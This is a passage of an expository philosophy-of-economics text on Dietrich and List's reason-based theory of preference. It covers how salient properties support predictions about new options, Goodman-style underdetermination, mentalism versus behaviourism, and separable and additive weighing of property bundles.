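These bundles include the context properties, so $K$ and $K_o$ must have the same context properties. The constraint on salience then implies that $M(K) = M(K_o)$.

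**Semi-courageous prediction.** The semi-courageous predictor ignores differences in properties that are not salient. It applies if

1. $K$ has the same context properties as some observed context $K_o$, so that $M(K) = M(K_o)$, and
2. the set of salient bundles on the menu in $K$ is the same as in some observed context $K_o'$.

The observed contexts $K_o$ and $K_o'$ may differ. The observer can learn from one dinner what is salient to the guest and from another which bundle she picks.

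**Courageous prediction** keeps condition 2 but relaxes condition 1. The new context has to match an observed one only in its causally relevant context properties, those that can affect what is salient. The observer identifies such a property by finding two observed contexts that differ both in that property and in what is salient. The two contexts must also differ minimally, meaning that no other observed context has context properties strictly between theirs.

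Suppose a shopper cares about status in a shop with background music and premium brands, but not in a shop with neither. If the observer has also seen her in a shop with music but no premium brands, that shop lies between the first two, and the observer should compare each of the first two with it. If there is no such intermediate shop, both the music and the brands count as causally relevant, because the observations cannot separate their effects.

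Dietrich and List prove that two contexts with the same causally relevant properties have the same salient properties. They connect the two contexts through a series in which each context differs minimally from the last. If different properties are salient at the two ends, the salient properties must change at some step, and the context properties that differ at that step are causally relevant. The observer can therefore copy $M(K)$ from any observed context with the same causally relevant properties as $K$. If the same properties were salient in every observed context, no context property is causally relevant, and every new context passes this part of the test.

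Now suppose that Bonnie has chosen only once, taking a big banana over a small apple, and that the observer has correctly concluded that she cares only about size. Each fruit was the last of its kind, so neither was polite, and the basket contained no chocolate. The two bundles were {small} and {big}. The predictors give the following results for three new baskets:

| New basket | Bundles | Cautious | Semi-courageous | Courageous |
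|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small mango, big melon | {small}, {big} | melon | melon | melon |
| Small mango, big mango | {small, polite}, {big, polite} | no prediction | big mango | big mango |
| Small apple, big chocolate-covered pear | {small, chocolate-offering}, {big, chocolate-offering} | no prediction | no prediction | pear |

All three predictors can predict the choice between the mango and the melon, although nobody has seen Bonnie choose either fruit. The two mangoes are harder because each is polite as long as the other is in the basket. Bonnie doesn't care about politeness, but the cautious predictor requires a match in that property too. In the basket with the pear, the salient bundles are again {small} and {big}, but the basket has a context property that no observed basket had. The courageous predictor ignores this difference because nothing in the observations indicates that context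 properties affect what is salient for Bonnie.

The choice of $\mathcal{P}$ affects how often each predictor applies. If the observer adds to $\mathcal{P}$ whether a fruit comes from Spain, the cautious predictor will apply to fewer baskets, but the other two will be unaffected as long as Bonnie does not care about the fruit's origin. If the observer adds whether it is raining, the semi-courageous predictor will also give no prediction on the first rainy evening.

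### When the predictions are right

Theorem 2 of the 2016 paper gives a sufficient condition for each predictor to be accurate, meaning right in every context where it applies. Let $R$ be the reasons structure the observer uses to explain the observed choices. An extension of $R$ keeps the same weighing relation and the same salient properties in the observed contexts, and also specifies which properties are salient in new contexts.

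- The cautious predictor is accurate if some reasons structure explains all of the agent's choices, in new contexts as well as observed ones.
- The semi-courageous predictor is accurate if some extension of $R$ explains all of them.
- The courageous predictor is accurate if some extension of $R$ explains all of them and has the same causally relevant context properties as $R$.

The condition for cautious prediction can be met even if $R$ is the wrong explanation. When it is met, every option on the new menu has a counterpart on an old menu with exactly the same properties. Any reasons structure treats counterparts alike. The observer's mistaken structure and the agent's true one both fit what the agent chose from the old menu, so they must also agree about the new one.

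Even cautious prediction can fail if $\mathcal{P}$ leaves out a property that matters. If Bonnie also cares about ripeness, she may take a ripe small mango over an unripe big melon, although their bundles match those of the apple and the banana. No reasons structure limited to the five properties could then explain all her choices.

Semi-courageous prediction depends on the observer having found the right salient properties. Suppose the guest who took the big banana was not Bonnie but Pauline, another of Dietrich and List's examples, who has William's weighing relation and never forgets her manners. Neither the apple nor the banana was polite, so she took the bigger fruit, as Bonnie would have done. An observer who concludes that she cares only about size will predict that she takes the big banana from a basket with one big banana and two small apples, since the salient bundles again seem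 to be {small} and {big} and the context properties have not changed. But Pauline will take an apple, because that is now the polite choice.

The cautious predictor avoids this mistake by making no prediction, since the apples are now polite. The observer's prediction about the two mangoes, however, would have been right for Pauline, because both mangoes are polite and she would take the bigger one. An incorrect explanation can therefore pass several tests before it fails. Other observations are ambiguous in the same way. Schwarz points out that when someone picks coffee in a red cup over tea in a blue one, the choice doesn't rule out that they are responding to the colour.

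An observer can correctly explain all of William's choices so far and still mispredict the next one. Suppose the observer has seen him only at dinners without chocolate, where he has taken a small apple from a basket with two small apples and one big banana. The observer correctly infers that he cares about size and politeness, and how he weighs them (his weighing relation). At the next dinner, the basket holds two small apples and one big chocolate-covered pear.

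The courageous predictor predicts wrongly here. The same properties were salient for William at every observed dinner, so no context property counts as causally relevant, and the predictor assumes that politeness will be salient again. The salient bundles would then be {small, polite} and {big}, as they were with the banana, so the predictor expects him to take an apple. In fact, he smells the chocolate and takes the pear. The semi-courageous predictor makes no prediction, because no observed basket contained chocolate.

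William meets the condition for semi-courageous prediction, because the observer's reasons structure can be extended to explain all his choices by dropping politeness from the salient properties whenever there is chocolate. But this extension makes chocolate causally relevant, which it was not in the original structure, so the condition for courageous prediction fails. Once the observer has seen him take the pear and revised the salience function accordingly, chocolate counts as causally relevant, and the courageous predictor will no longer treat baskets with and without chocolate alike.

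### How representative the observations must be

Dietrich and List say that how likely the theorem's conditions are to hold depends partly on how many contexts the observer has seen and how varied they were. A reasons structure can easily fit a handful of choices, so fitting them is weak evidence that it will fit the rest. *Reason-Based Rationalization* (Dietrich and List 2014), an earlier version of the paper, describes the extreme case, in which every observed menu contains a single option. The agent takes the only option available, so her choices are no evidence that she responds to reasons.

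A large and varied set of observations also makes the observer less likely to have missed a salient property, as with Pauline, or a causally relevant context property, as with William. Dietrich and List illustrate the second problem with a consumer whom the observer has never seen in a shop with luxury goods. The observations therefore can't show how the presence of luxury goods would affect what the consumer cares about.

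Ideally, they say, the observed contexts would resemble a large random sample of all the contexts in which the observer wants to predict choices. This is hard to arrange when some of those contexts contain options that do not exist yet. But the observed contexts can still have a representative range of properties, even if they lack the new options. Someone who has watched Bonnie choose among apples, bananas and oranges of every size, including some that were the last one left of their kind, has good evidence about how she will choose among mangoes.

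An observer has less reason to be confident about context properties that have never varied. The courageous predictor treats a property that was absent from every observed context the same as one that has varied many times without effect. An observer might reasonably trust courageous prediction for the property that has varied, but use only semi-courageous prediction for the one that has always been absent. The observer would then make no prediction about Bonnie and the chocolate-covered pear, even though the courageous prediction happens to be correct.

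### Matching a new menu to an old one

All three predictors require the new menu, as the agent perceives it, to match a menu the observer has already seen. The cautious predictor also requires a match in properties that are not salient. The number of options with each bundle doesn't matter. For Bonnie, a basket with ten small mangoes and one big one has the same two salient bundles as the apple and the banana had.

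However, the set of bundles must be exactly the same, which rules out some easy predictions. If the basket contains only two big mangoes, the only salient bundle is {big}. The observed basket offered both {small} and {big}, so none of the predictors applies, although Bonnie would clearly be happy with either mango. The predictors also don't apply to a basket with a small, a medium and a big fruit if the observer has seen her choose only between two sizes at a time.

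Because of this restriction, each prediction amounts to copying an old choice. Once the observer knows which properties are salient, a list of the bundles the agent has picked from each set gives the same predictions as her weighing relation. The weighing relation therefore adds little more to prediction here than the preference relation does when the classical theory predicts choices in a recurring situation. The improvement over the classical theory comes from recognising that two different fruits can have the same salient properties and so present the agent with the same choice.

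In a footnote, Dietrich and List describe a looser rule that does use the weighing relation. It keeps the courageous predictor's requirement about causally relevant context properties but doesn't require the menu to match an old one. The menu only needs to contain a bundle that the weighing relation ranks at least as high as every other bundle on it. The two big mangoes meet this condition. So does the basket with three sizes, if the observer has seen Bonnie take a big fruit over a medium one and, on another occasion, over a small one. The observer doesn't need to know how she ranks medium against small.

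The looser rule is riskier because the observer may have guessed parts of the weighing relation. When the new menu matches an old one, any two weighing relations that fit the old choice under the same salience function give the same prediction. Under the looser rule, their predictions can differ. Suppose the observer has seen Bonnie take big over medium and medium over small, but has never seen her choose between big and small. To predict that she will take big over small, the observer has to assume that her weighing relation is transitive. This is a safe assumption about fruit sizes, but the 2016 framework does not require weighing relations to be transitive, and the car buyer with the circular ranking would violate the assumption.

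A prediction still requires a top-ranked bundle. If the weighing relation does not rank one bundle on the menu against the others, as with the papaya, the observer may be unable to predict a choice from that menu. The shopper may firmly prefer apples to bananas, but once papayas are also on sale, the observer cannot say that she will rank apples first without knowing how she ranks them against papayas.

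### Why a list of old options is not enough

To predict Bonnie's choices, someone must first decide which mango is big. The predictors include no rule for this step, since they take the properties of every option, including the new ones, as given. In the 2014 version, Dietrich and List state explicitly that it must already be settled whether each property applies across an extended set of options and contexts that includes the new ones. The 2016 version makes the same assumption, since $X$ includes all the new options from the start.

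Dietrich and List's 2012 theorems concern a fixed stock of options and allow a property to be simply a set of options. An observer cannot use such a set to classify new options. Suppose the observer defines "big" as a list of the big fruits that have appeared in the basket so far, and "small" as a list of the small ones. Neither mango is on either list, so if the observer takes the lists literally, both mangoes have the same empty salient bundle, and the observer would predict that Bonnie is indifferent between them.

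The observer could add the two mangoes to the lists, but the lists do not determine where they should go. "Big" could apply to both mangoes, to neither, to the larger one only or to the smaller one only, and all four extensions are consistent with all of Bonnie's past choices. If every fruit that is not big counts as small, one of these extensions implies that she will take the larger mango, and another implies that she will take the smaller one.

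To tell whether a new fruit is big, the observer needs a test that states the property's application conditions. If "big" means "weighs more than 300 grams", the observer can weigh both mangoes to find out which one, if either, is big. A complete list of all big fruits, past and future, would also work in principle, but nobody can write one before the fruits exist without using such a test.

Application conditions also help the observer to tell features of an option from features of its context. Dietrich and List note that if only one context has been observed, no property can count as depending on the context, because the context has not varied. An observer who has seen a single basket, containing one apple, and has listed the apple as "not polite" cannot tell from the list whether this is a fact about apples or about that basket. Dietrich and List assume, for simplicity, that the classification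 of properties stays the same as new options and contexts are added, which they think is roughly right if the observations are extensive enough. An observer who knows that "polite" means "not the last of its kind" can classify the property without extensive observations, and can apply it to any new basket by counting the fruit.

A property can have clear application conditions and still be useless for prediction. Dietrich and List show that the classical theory is a special case of theirs in which the only properties are of the form "the option is $x$". Each option then has its own property, such as being this apple or being that banana, and ranking bundles of properties amounts to ranking options. A new mango has the property of being that mango, which no observed option had, so a menu that includes it cannot match any observed menu. The classical theory has trouble with new options because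 it uses only properties that no two options share. A property can support a prediction about new options only if both old and new options can meet its application conditions.

They must also be the conditions the agent herself uses. Suppose Bonnie judges size by weight and the observer judges it by length. They may agree about every apple and banana that has ever been in the basket. If the host then puts out a short, heavy mango and a long, light chilli pepper, the observer will expect her to take the pepper.

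## Which properties explain a preference

An agent's past choices often fit several accounts of which properties she responds to. In Schwarz's example, someone prefers coffee to peppermint tea because of its taste, but the coffee comes in a red cup and the tea in a blue one. An observer might conclude that only the colour of the cup is salient to her, and that she ranks {red cup} above {blue cup}. This explanation implies the preference she actually has, even though the colour is not one of her reasons.

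### Properties that coincide

The example is an instance of a general argument:

1. The observer's evidence is what the agent chose from the menus seen so far.
2. A reasons structure accounts for this evidence if it generates those choices.
3. If two properties belonged to exactly the same options on those menus, replacing one with the other throughout a reasons structure makes no difference to the choices it generates there.
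4. Any property the agent responds to coincides in this way with some other property, and the two come apart among options she has yet to meet.

It follows that past choices do not determine which property she responds to, and that the candidates disagree about some of her future choices.

Suppose the drinker can now choose between tea in a red cup and coffee in a blue one. She will take the coffee if she cares about the taste, and the tea if she cares about the colour of the cup. The two explanations predict the same choice from every earlier menu but opposite choices from this one, so an observer needs only a single choice from the new menu to reject one of them.

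Premise 4 is the surprising one. An observer can break coincidences like the one with the cups one at a time, by serving the coffee cold, decaffeinated or in a glass, but Nelson Goodman showed in 1955 why some rival properties always remain. He called an object "grue" if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence seems to support "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green". In the drinker's case, a similar rival is the property of tasting of coffee before Friday and of tea from Friday on. However the observer arranges the cups before Friday, the drinker's choices will fit this property as well as they fit the taste of coffee.

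Goodman's problem affects all reasoning from past to future, so it is not specific to theories of preference. David Lewis replied in 1983 that some properties are more natural than others, because the things that share them genuinely resemble one another. Other things being equal, an interpreter should credit people with thoughts and desires about the more natural properties. This rule favours the taste of coffee over the Friday property. It helps less with the cups, since redness and the taste of coffee seem about equally natural. It can also mislead, because people care about politeness and status, which are hardly natural in Lewis's sense, and a Catholic who eats fish on Fridays responds to a property defined partly by the day of the week.

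### Explanations that fit any choices

Dietrich and List show how badly things can go if the observer may cite any property whatever. Let the list $\mathcal{P}$ of potentially relevant properties include, for every option $x$ and every context $K$ that offers it, the property of being $x$ in $K$. Nothing else has this property, so they call it maximally specific. The observer can now treat all such properties as salient in every context and rank

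$$\{x \text{ in } K\} \geq \{y \text{ in } K\}$$

whenever the agent was willing to choose $x$ from $K$ while $y$ was available. Any pattern of choices fits. Recall the shopper who takes the apple from the full basket but the banana when there are only apples and bananas, a pattern that no preference order over fruit can produce. The new structure ranks "apple in the full basket" above "banana in the full basket", and "banana in the small basket" above "apple in the small basket". Dietrich and List regard this as no better than a teacher saying she chose teaching because she preferred it. It also predicts nothing about new baskets.

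A particular reasons structure can still be false. For example, the hypothesis that Bonnie cares only about size fails if she takes a small mango over a big one. Only the general hypothesis that some reasons structure fits an agent's choices becomes irrefutable. With a short list of properties, that hypothesis can fail too. Suppose $\mathcal{P}$ contains only the five properties of the fruit-basket example, which do not include colour. If a guest will take a red apple but not a green apple of the same size from the same basket, no reasons structure based on those five properties can explain her choices.

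Even a sensible list leaves it unclear whether an agent's attention has changed or whether he has complicated values. Coco, another of Dietrich and List's dinner guests, takes any fruit indifferently when the basket contains no chocolate-covered fruit. When it does, the smell makes him hungry and he takes the largest fruit available. Two reasons structures generate exactly these choices:

- **Shifting salience.** Without chocolate, nothing is salient to Coco, so every fruit has the empty bundle and all of them tie. With chocolate, the three sizes are salient, and he ranks {big} above {medium} above {small}.
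- **Constant salience.** The three sizes and the presence of chocolate are salient to him at every dinner. He is indifferent between all bundles that lack the property "chocolate-offering", and ranks bundles that include it by size.

Dietrich and List prove that every reasons structure has a double of this kind, with constant salience and the same choices in every context. To build it, make every property that was ever salient, and every context property, salient everywhere. Contexts with the same context properties must have the same salient properties, so each enlarged bundle now determines which properties used to be salient in its context. For bundles $S$ and $T$ that occur together in a context $K$, the new weighing relation sets aside everything else:

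$$S \geq^* T \iff S \cap M(K) \geq T \cap M(K)$$

Swapping the cups separated taste from colour, but no experiment with new baskets can show from Coco's choices alone whether smells sway him or he follows a settled policy about fruit and chocolate. Dietrich and List associate shifts in salience, as when a smell or a turn of phrase sways someone, with bounded rationality. They associate a stable concern for features of the situation, such as what is polite, with a more sophisticated kind of rationality.

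The difference can also matter to an observer with incomplete evidence. Suppose the observer has seen Coco choose only among small and medium fruit at dinners without chocolate, and a big melon now appears at such a dinner. If nothing is salient to Coco at these dinners, he will be indifferent again. If size is salient to him at every dinner, the observer does not yet know how he ranks {big} when there is no chocolate.

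### Limiting the list of properties

Dietrich and List reply that $\mathcal{P}$ is an auxiliary hypothesis, an extra assumption that a theory needs to yield testable predictions. A plausible $\mathcal{P}$ excludes maximally specific properties and features that could hardly motivate anyone, such as whether a yoghurt's label has an even number of letters. Following the philosophers Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine, they note that nearly all scientific theories depend on auxiliary hypotheses. For example, when nineteenth-century astronomers found that Mercury's orbit departed from Newton's predictions, the mathematician Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and posited an unseen planet, Vulcan, whose gravity would account for the difference. Evidence against Newton's theory accumulated, and Einstein's eventually replaced it.

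List told Herfeld that the classical theory of choice also needs an auxiliary hypothesis, about what the options are, because it too fits any behaviour if each option can occur in only one context. This is a fair answer to economists who think the classical theory works from choices alone. It shows that the reason-based theory is no worse off than the classical one, but it doesn't show which list of properties an observer should use.

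A hypothesis about what someone cares about gains credibility if the observer can check it against something other than the choices that prompted it. Astronomers had this kind of check when they posited unseen planets, because they could search for them with a telescope instead of relying only on the orbit they were trying to explain. Le Verrier posited a planet to explain irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune close to where he said it would be. Vulcan was a similar guess, but it failed. An independent check is a better standard than plausibility, which won't exclude the red cup because some people do care what they drink from.

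### Evidence for choosing among explanations

Under one of Dietrich and List's criteria, a property counts as salient only if it makes an observable difference to choice. In their formal test, a property is revealed salient in a context if adding it to, or removing it from, one of two competing bundles changes whether the agent will choose an option. The contexts compared must have the same context properties, so someone's choice of moisturiser over sunscreen on a cloudy day is not evidence about whether protection from ultraviolet light is salient to her when the sun is out.

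Serving the tea in a red cup is one such test. These tests require menus with the right variations, and some variations are impossible. For example, a yoghurt that is 80% fat-free is also 20% fat, so no menu can offer one property without the other. Dietrich and List define properties intensionally, so they still count these as two properties. Schwarz doubts that an outcome determines a list of properties when the properties are this fine-grained. A natural answer is that the yoghurt has both properties and the label affects which one is salient. If so, the observer has to vary the label to find out which property explains the preference.

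Parsimony is another criterion. Dietrich and List favour reasons structures with few salient properties, little variation in salience and a weighing relation that ranks few bundles. They acknowledge that these aims can conflict, as they do for Coco. An explanation in which salience shifts from one dinner to the next needs at most three salient properties and a ranking of four bundles, while one with constant salience needs four properties and a ranking of at least six bundles. An observer can't use parsimony to choose between them without knowing how much a change in salience should count against an explanation.

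Other kinds of evidence may decide which properties explain a preference. List mentions that people might be unable to focus on more than three or four properties at once. This would count heavily against constant salience in general, since the construction makes every property salient that matters in any situation. Verbal reports and measurements of the brain's response to particular properties can also help. Dietrich and List suggest that people may know what they care about in a situation better than they know why they care about it. So Coco might report reliably that he wanted a big fruit tonight, but unreliably on whether the smell of chocolate made him want one.

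List also cites the philosopher Donald Davidson's principle of charity, by which interpreters should assume that people are as rational and reasonable as the evidence allows. By this principle, taste is a more likely reason than cup colour for choosing a drink. The principle seems riskier to apply to Coco, because an interpreter who always prefers the flattering explanation will never discover that a smell has influenced somebody.

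### Measuring attention from choices

Some economists try to measure salience directly from choices. Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik (2026), in *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes*, model a person who attends to each attribute (their word for a property) with some probability and ranks the options separately by each attribute. A smartphone buyer might attend to screen size more often than to the camera. The model has two versions, which combine the attributes differently. The paper proves that choice data uniquely determine the attention probabilities and the rankings in both versions.

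The proof assumes that the observer already knows the attributes and can see how people choose when only one of them affects the choice. Online shops may come close, because customers filter products by features such as size or delivery time. But a customer who filters phones by screen size may then pick one for its colour, so the theorem does not remove Schwarz's difficulty. It shows how much an observer can learn once someone has decided which properties might explain a preference and how to isolate them.

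The observer's inferences also depend on how the attributes combine. Suppose one attribute ranks three options in the order $x$, $y$, $z$ and attracts attention with probability 0.6, while another ranks them $y$, $x$, $z$ and attracts attention with probability 0.9. If an option earns credit only for attributes on which it comes first, and attention combines by multiplication, the person chooses $x$, $y$ and $z$ with probabilities 0.03, 0.18 and 0.01. Otherwise she sticks with a default, such as buying nothing. With the same rankings and attention, the probabilities are 0.3, 0.325 and 0.125 if an option earns credit for its full rank on each attribute and attention combines by averaging.

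The two versions also differ on the attraction effect, in which an option becomes more popular after a clearly inferior version of it is added to the menu. The averaging version can produce the effect with a fixed set of attributes, but the multiplying version can do so only if the inferior option changes which attributes are relevant. Dietrich and List find a similar ambiguity in their own framework. The effect could arise because a person always cares about how many available options an option beats, or because the menu determines which particular comparisons are salient. The attraction effect alone therefore does not show that salience has shifted.

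### Whether salience is real

If no choice could ever separate two explanations, one might doubt that they are really different. Behaviourists about economics hold that preferences are nothing more than patterns in choice. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a strong version of this view in 2008, under the name "mindless economics". For a behaviourist of this kind, the two explanations of Coco are one theory in two notations. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend the opposing view, mentalism, on which preferences and beliefs are as real as electrons. Their argument has three premises:

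1. The best theories of economic decision-making are committed to relations or functions that play the role of preferences or beliefs. A theory is committed to whatever occurs in all its admissible models, meaning all the ways the world could be that fit the theory as its users intend it.
2. In a normal science, researchers should provisionally accept the things to which their best theories are committed, unless they have independent reasons to doubt those theories.
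3. Economics is a normal science.

So economists should provisionally accept that these relations and functions correspond to real mental states. Dietrich and List allow that economists might use only choices as evidence, but economists' theories could still be about more than choices, just as archaeologists dig up pots and pans but theorize about how people lived.

The argument supports salience less strongly than it supports preferences in general. It covers salience only if the reason-based theory is among the best theories of choice, and List told Herfeld that the theory's details still need developing. The argument also gives no reason to prefer one theory over another that explains the evidence equally well. In that situation, Dietrich and List advise looking for more evidence. For example, Sen's dinner guest, who leaves the largest apple, might be following a norm of politeness or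 seeking the other guests' approval. These explanations may imply the same choices at the table but different answers to a sincere question about motives. They might also imply different choices if nobody could see who took which apple.

In *Functionalism and the Role of Psychology in Economics*, Clarke raises a dilemma for the version of mentalism that Dietrich and List favour, on which a state counts as a preference because of the role it plays, whatever its physical basis. Clarke argues that if anything that plays the right role counts, hypotheses about mental states amount to no more than hypotheses about which inputs lead to which choices. If only some of the things that play that role count, Clarke argues, economists commit themselves to risky claims about the brain.

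Coco's case gives mentalists a reason to take the risk. The two explanations differ only if salience does more than produce his choices, perhaps by affecting what he looks at, remembers or says. Otherwise, any mechanism that produces his choices fits both. Clarke illustrates a functionalist hypothesis with such effects. If a woman called Eve has a high utility for hearing Aerosmith, she gets excited and smiles when one of their songs comes on.

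Other philosophers have looked for a middle way. Francesco Guala argues in *Preferences* (2019) that preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs, and that many mechanisms can produce them. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, keeps preferences behavioural but uses the agent's beliefs to help describe her options. A description should include any feature whose perceived presence or absence would change her choice. For Schwarz's drinker, that means the taste and not the cup. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, objects that the obvious explanation for such a change is that the feature matters to her. The proposal would then rely on the information about motives that behaviourists wanted to do without.

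Beck also answers an example from Thoma's *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*. A woman drinks coffee one day for the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To be consistent, her preferences would have to rank options described in as much detail as "tea before a meeting". Thoma doubts that people usually form such detailed attitudes, and concludes that the preferences in decision theory are not mental states. Beck replies that the preference can be the whole mechanism behind her choices, including the parts she is unaware of. An observer who saw her only on days without meetings might conclude that she always prefers coffee. This conclusion would fit every observed choice but be wrong about the mechanism.

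The reason-based model suggests a further reply to Thoma. If the woman values taste and calmness, and calmness becomes salient when a meeting is due, her detailed preference follows, so she does not need a ready-made attitude to tea before meetings.

### What makes a property salient

Schwarz's deeper complaint is that Dietrich and List give no informative account of what it is for the taste to be salient and the colour not. They could say that a property is salient exactly when it is a reason for the agent's preferences, but then explaining reasons as salient properties would be circular. It would also be unclear what attention has to do with salience, although shifts of attention are supposed to explain why preferences change between situations. The circularity would undermine the claim to have said what a motivating reason is, but it would do little harm to prediction, because an observer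 can form hypotheses about someone's reasons without a theory of what reasons are.

The three accounts of salience in Dietrich and List's *Noûs* paper don't help much with the cups. The drinker can tell red from blue and understands what the colours are like. She may well notice the cup, and even admire it, without this affecting her choice. Using the colour as a criterion would affect her choice, but that is very close to having the colour as a reason. So if every salient property has to be a reason, Schwarz's charge still holds against all three accounts.

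Dietrich and List could drop that requirement. The colour of the cup might then be salient to the drinker because she attends to it, even if she is indifferent between coffee in a red cup and coffee in a blue one. A salient property would be a reason only if it can make a bundle better or worse than an otherwise similar bundle without it. Schwarz himself suggests that reasons make a difference to value in this way. Attention would determine which properties are salient, and the weighing relation would determine which of those are reasons, so neither notion would be defined in terms of the other. But the weighing relation would have to cover coffee in a blue cup, which the drinker may never have compared with anything.

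## Ranking combinations of properties never compared before

An observer still cannot tell where the shopper would rank the papaya, which needs a knife and does not keep, because nothing in the general model connects its empty bundle to the three bundles she has ranked. She might rank it last because it has neither property she wants, or first because she sees a fruit with neither as a luxury. To rule out either answer, the observer needs a further assumption about how her rankings of different bundles are related.

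### Cancelling shared properties

The usual assumption is separability. A weighing relation is separable if, for any bundles $A$ and $B$ and any set $T$ of properties that overlaps with neither and can occur together with each,

$$A \geq B \iff A \cup T \geq B \cup T$$

An agent with such a relation can cancel whatever two bundles share. The shopper prefers apples to bananas, and she can eat both without tools. Cancelling that shared property leaves $\{\text{keeps}\} > \emptyset$. The coconut's bundle is $\{\text{keeps}\}$ and the papaya's is empty, so the papaya goes below the coconut. The coconut was last until now, so only one of the seven possible places remains for the papaya.

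Dietrich and List show in the second theorem of *Where do preferences come from?* when an agent's preferences have this form. They replace their second axiom with a stronger one. For any two possible states with $M \subset M'$,

$$\text{if } x \text{ and } y \text{ have the same properties in } M' \setminus M, \text{ then } x \succeq_M y \iff x \succeq_{M'} y$$

The weaker axiom applies only when both options lack all the added properties. The stronger one also applies when both have them, so if healthiness becomes salient, the agent's preference between two healthy cakes must not change. The theorem assumes that $\mathcal{M}$ is subset-closed, meaning that every subset of a possible motivational state is also possible. Under this assumption, preferences satisfy the first axiom and the stronger second axiom if and only if some separable weighing relation represents them.

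The papaya shows how the axioms produce this result:

1. The apple and the banana do not differ in whether they need tools. By the stronger axiom, the shopper still prefers the apple when only keeping is salient.
2. In that state she is indifferent between the apple and the coconut, which both keep, and between the banana and the papaya, which both spoil. She therefore prefers the coconut to the papaya.
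3. When tools become salient again, this preference stays the same, because both fruits need them.

The argument relies on a state in which only keeping is salient. If the shopper always cares about both properties, there are no two states to compare, so the stronger axiom holds trivially and the papaya could be ranked anywhere. Subset closure excludes such cases. It also excludes someone who can never stop noticing prices, even though that person may meet the intersection condition of the first theorem. An observer can still assume that such an agent's weighing relation is separable, but her changes in preference don't support that assumption.

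### How many comparisons remain

Three properties form 8 bundles and 28 pairs of bundles. If we remove the properties that two bundles share, each property belongs to the first bundle only, the second only, or neither, which gives $3^3 = 27$ arrangements. One of these compares the empty bundle with itself, and the other 26 count each comparison twice, so there are 13 distinct comparisons. With $k$ properties, there are $(3^k - 1)/2$.

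| Properties | Bundles | Pairs of bundles | Pairs left after cancelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 28 | 13 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 523,776 | 29,524 |

With ten properties, separability makes about 94% of the comparisons unnecessary, and transitivity settles many of the others. But neither helps with two bundles that share no properties and aren't connected by a chain of known rankings. Suppose an agent welcomes both sweetness and health. Separability then ranks $\{S, H\}$ above both $\{S\}$ and $\{H\}$, and ranks each of those above the empty bundle. It does not settle whether she will choose a cake that is only sweet or one that is only healthy.

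Even a full ranking of the individual properties can leave some combinations unranked relative to each other. If the agent also welcomes cheapness ($C$), and ranks $\{S\}$ above $\{H\}$ above $\{C\}$, then 12 of the 13 comparisons follow. The exception is $\{S\}$ against $\{H, C\}$, because her main concern may or may not outweigh the two lesser ones together.

### One weight for each property

Numbers can settle this last comparison. In the simplest form of multi-attribute utility theory, the approach that Schwarz sees behind the reason-based model, an analyst gives each property $P$ a weight $w(P)$, which is negative if the property is unwelcome. The value of a bundle is the sum

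$$W(A) = \sum_{P \in A} w(P)$$

and $A \geq B$ exactly when $W(A) \geq W(B)$. Ten weights then rank all 1,024 bundles, including those the agent has never met. The players in the prisoner's dilemma who added up payoffs had a weighing relation of this kind.

The sizes of the weights matter as well as their order. If sweetness, health and cheapness have weights 4, 3 and 2, the healthy, cheap cake beats the sweet one by 5 to 4. With weights 6, 3 and 2, it loses by 5 to 6. Gambles are one way to measure the sizes. Suppose the agent ranks gambles by expected utility, and is indifferent between a cake that is only healthy and a gamble that gives a three-in-four chance of a cake that is only sweet and a one-in-four chance of a cake with none of the three properties. Then health has three quarters of the weight of sweetness.

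Gambles also provide a strict test of whether the utility of a bundle is the sum of the utilities of its properties. One coin toss gives $\{S, H\}$ or the empty bundle, and another gives $\{S\}$ or $\{H\}$. Each property has an even chance in both tosses, so an agent with additive utilities must be indifferent between them. Someone who wants to be sure of at least one good thing will prefer the second toss, even if her ranking of the cakes themselves is separable.

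When all choices are between sure things, a separable ranking may have no weights, although every ranking by weights is separable because shared properties add the same amount to both sides. The statistician Bruno de Finetti conjectured that any ranking of events by likelihood that obeys the cancelling rule fits some assignment of probabilities, which is equivalent to saying that every separable ranking has weights. *Revealed Invariant Preference* (2024) recounts that Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg disproved this conjecture in 1959 with a ranking of the subsets of a five-element set.

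Edelman, Gvozdeva and Slinko (2011), in *Simplicial Complexes Obtained from Qualitative Probability Orders*, describe an order of this kind, which one can turn into the preferences of someone looking for a flat. She gives points to five features: 7 for a bath, 10 for a lift, 16 for a balcony, 20 for a garden and 22 for a view. She follows the totals with one exception. She prefers a flat with a bath and a lift (17 points) to one with a garden (20 points), and makes the same exception if both flats also have a balcony, a view or both. No other total lies between the two in any of these cases, so her ranking stays transitive. It is also separable. But it includes these four preferences:

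| She prefers | to | Original points |
|---|---|---|
| bath, garden | lift, balcony | 27 against 26 |
| balcony, view | bath, lift, garden | 38 against 37 |
| lift, garden | bath, view | 30 against 29 |
| bath, lift | garden | 17 against 20 |

The bath, the lift and the garden each occur twice in both of the first two columns, and the balcony and the view each occur once. The two columns therefore have the same total, whatever the weights. But weights that fitted her preferences would have to give the first column more in every row, and so a higher total, which is impossible.

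Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg proved that a separable ranking in which every property is welcome has weights if and only if it contains no balanced list like this one, of any length. With fewer than five properties, no such ranking contains one.

Assuming weights does little practical damage in this example. With weights of 7, 10, 14, 17 and 20, in the same order of features, all four rows become ties and none of her other preferences is reversed. Edelman and colleagues report that weights this close can always be found for five properties, but not always for six. An observer who assumes weights therefore risks some errors that separability alone would not cause, but has far fewer things to find out.

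For properties that come in degrees, such as a wine's sweetness, a function $v_i$ on each dimension replaces the weight, and the utility of an option is $\sum_i v_i(x_i)$. Separability alone does not guarantee this additive form either. *A Theory of Network Games Part 1* (2026) traces the search for sufficient conditions back to Gérard Debreu's work in 1959.

### Putting properties in order of priority

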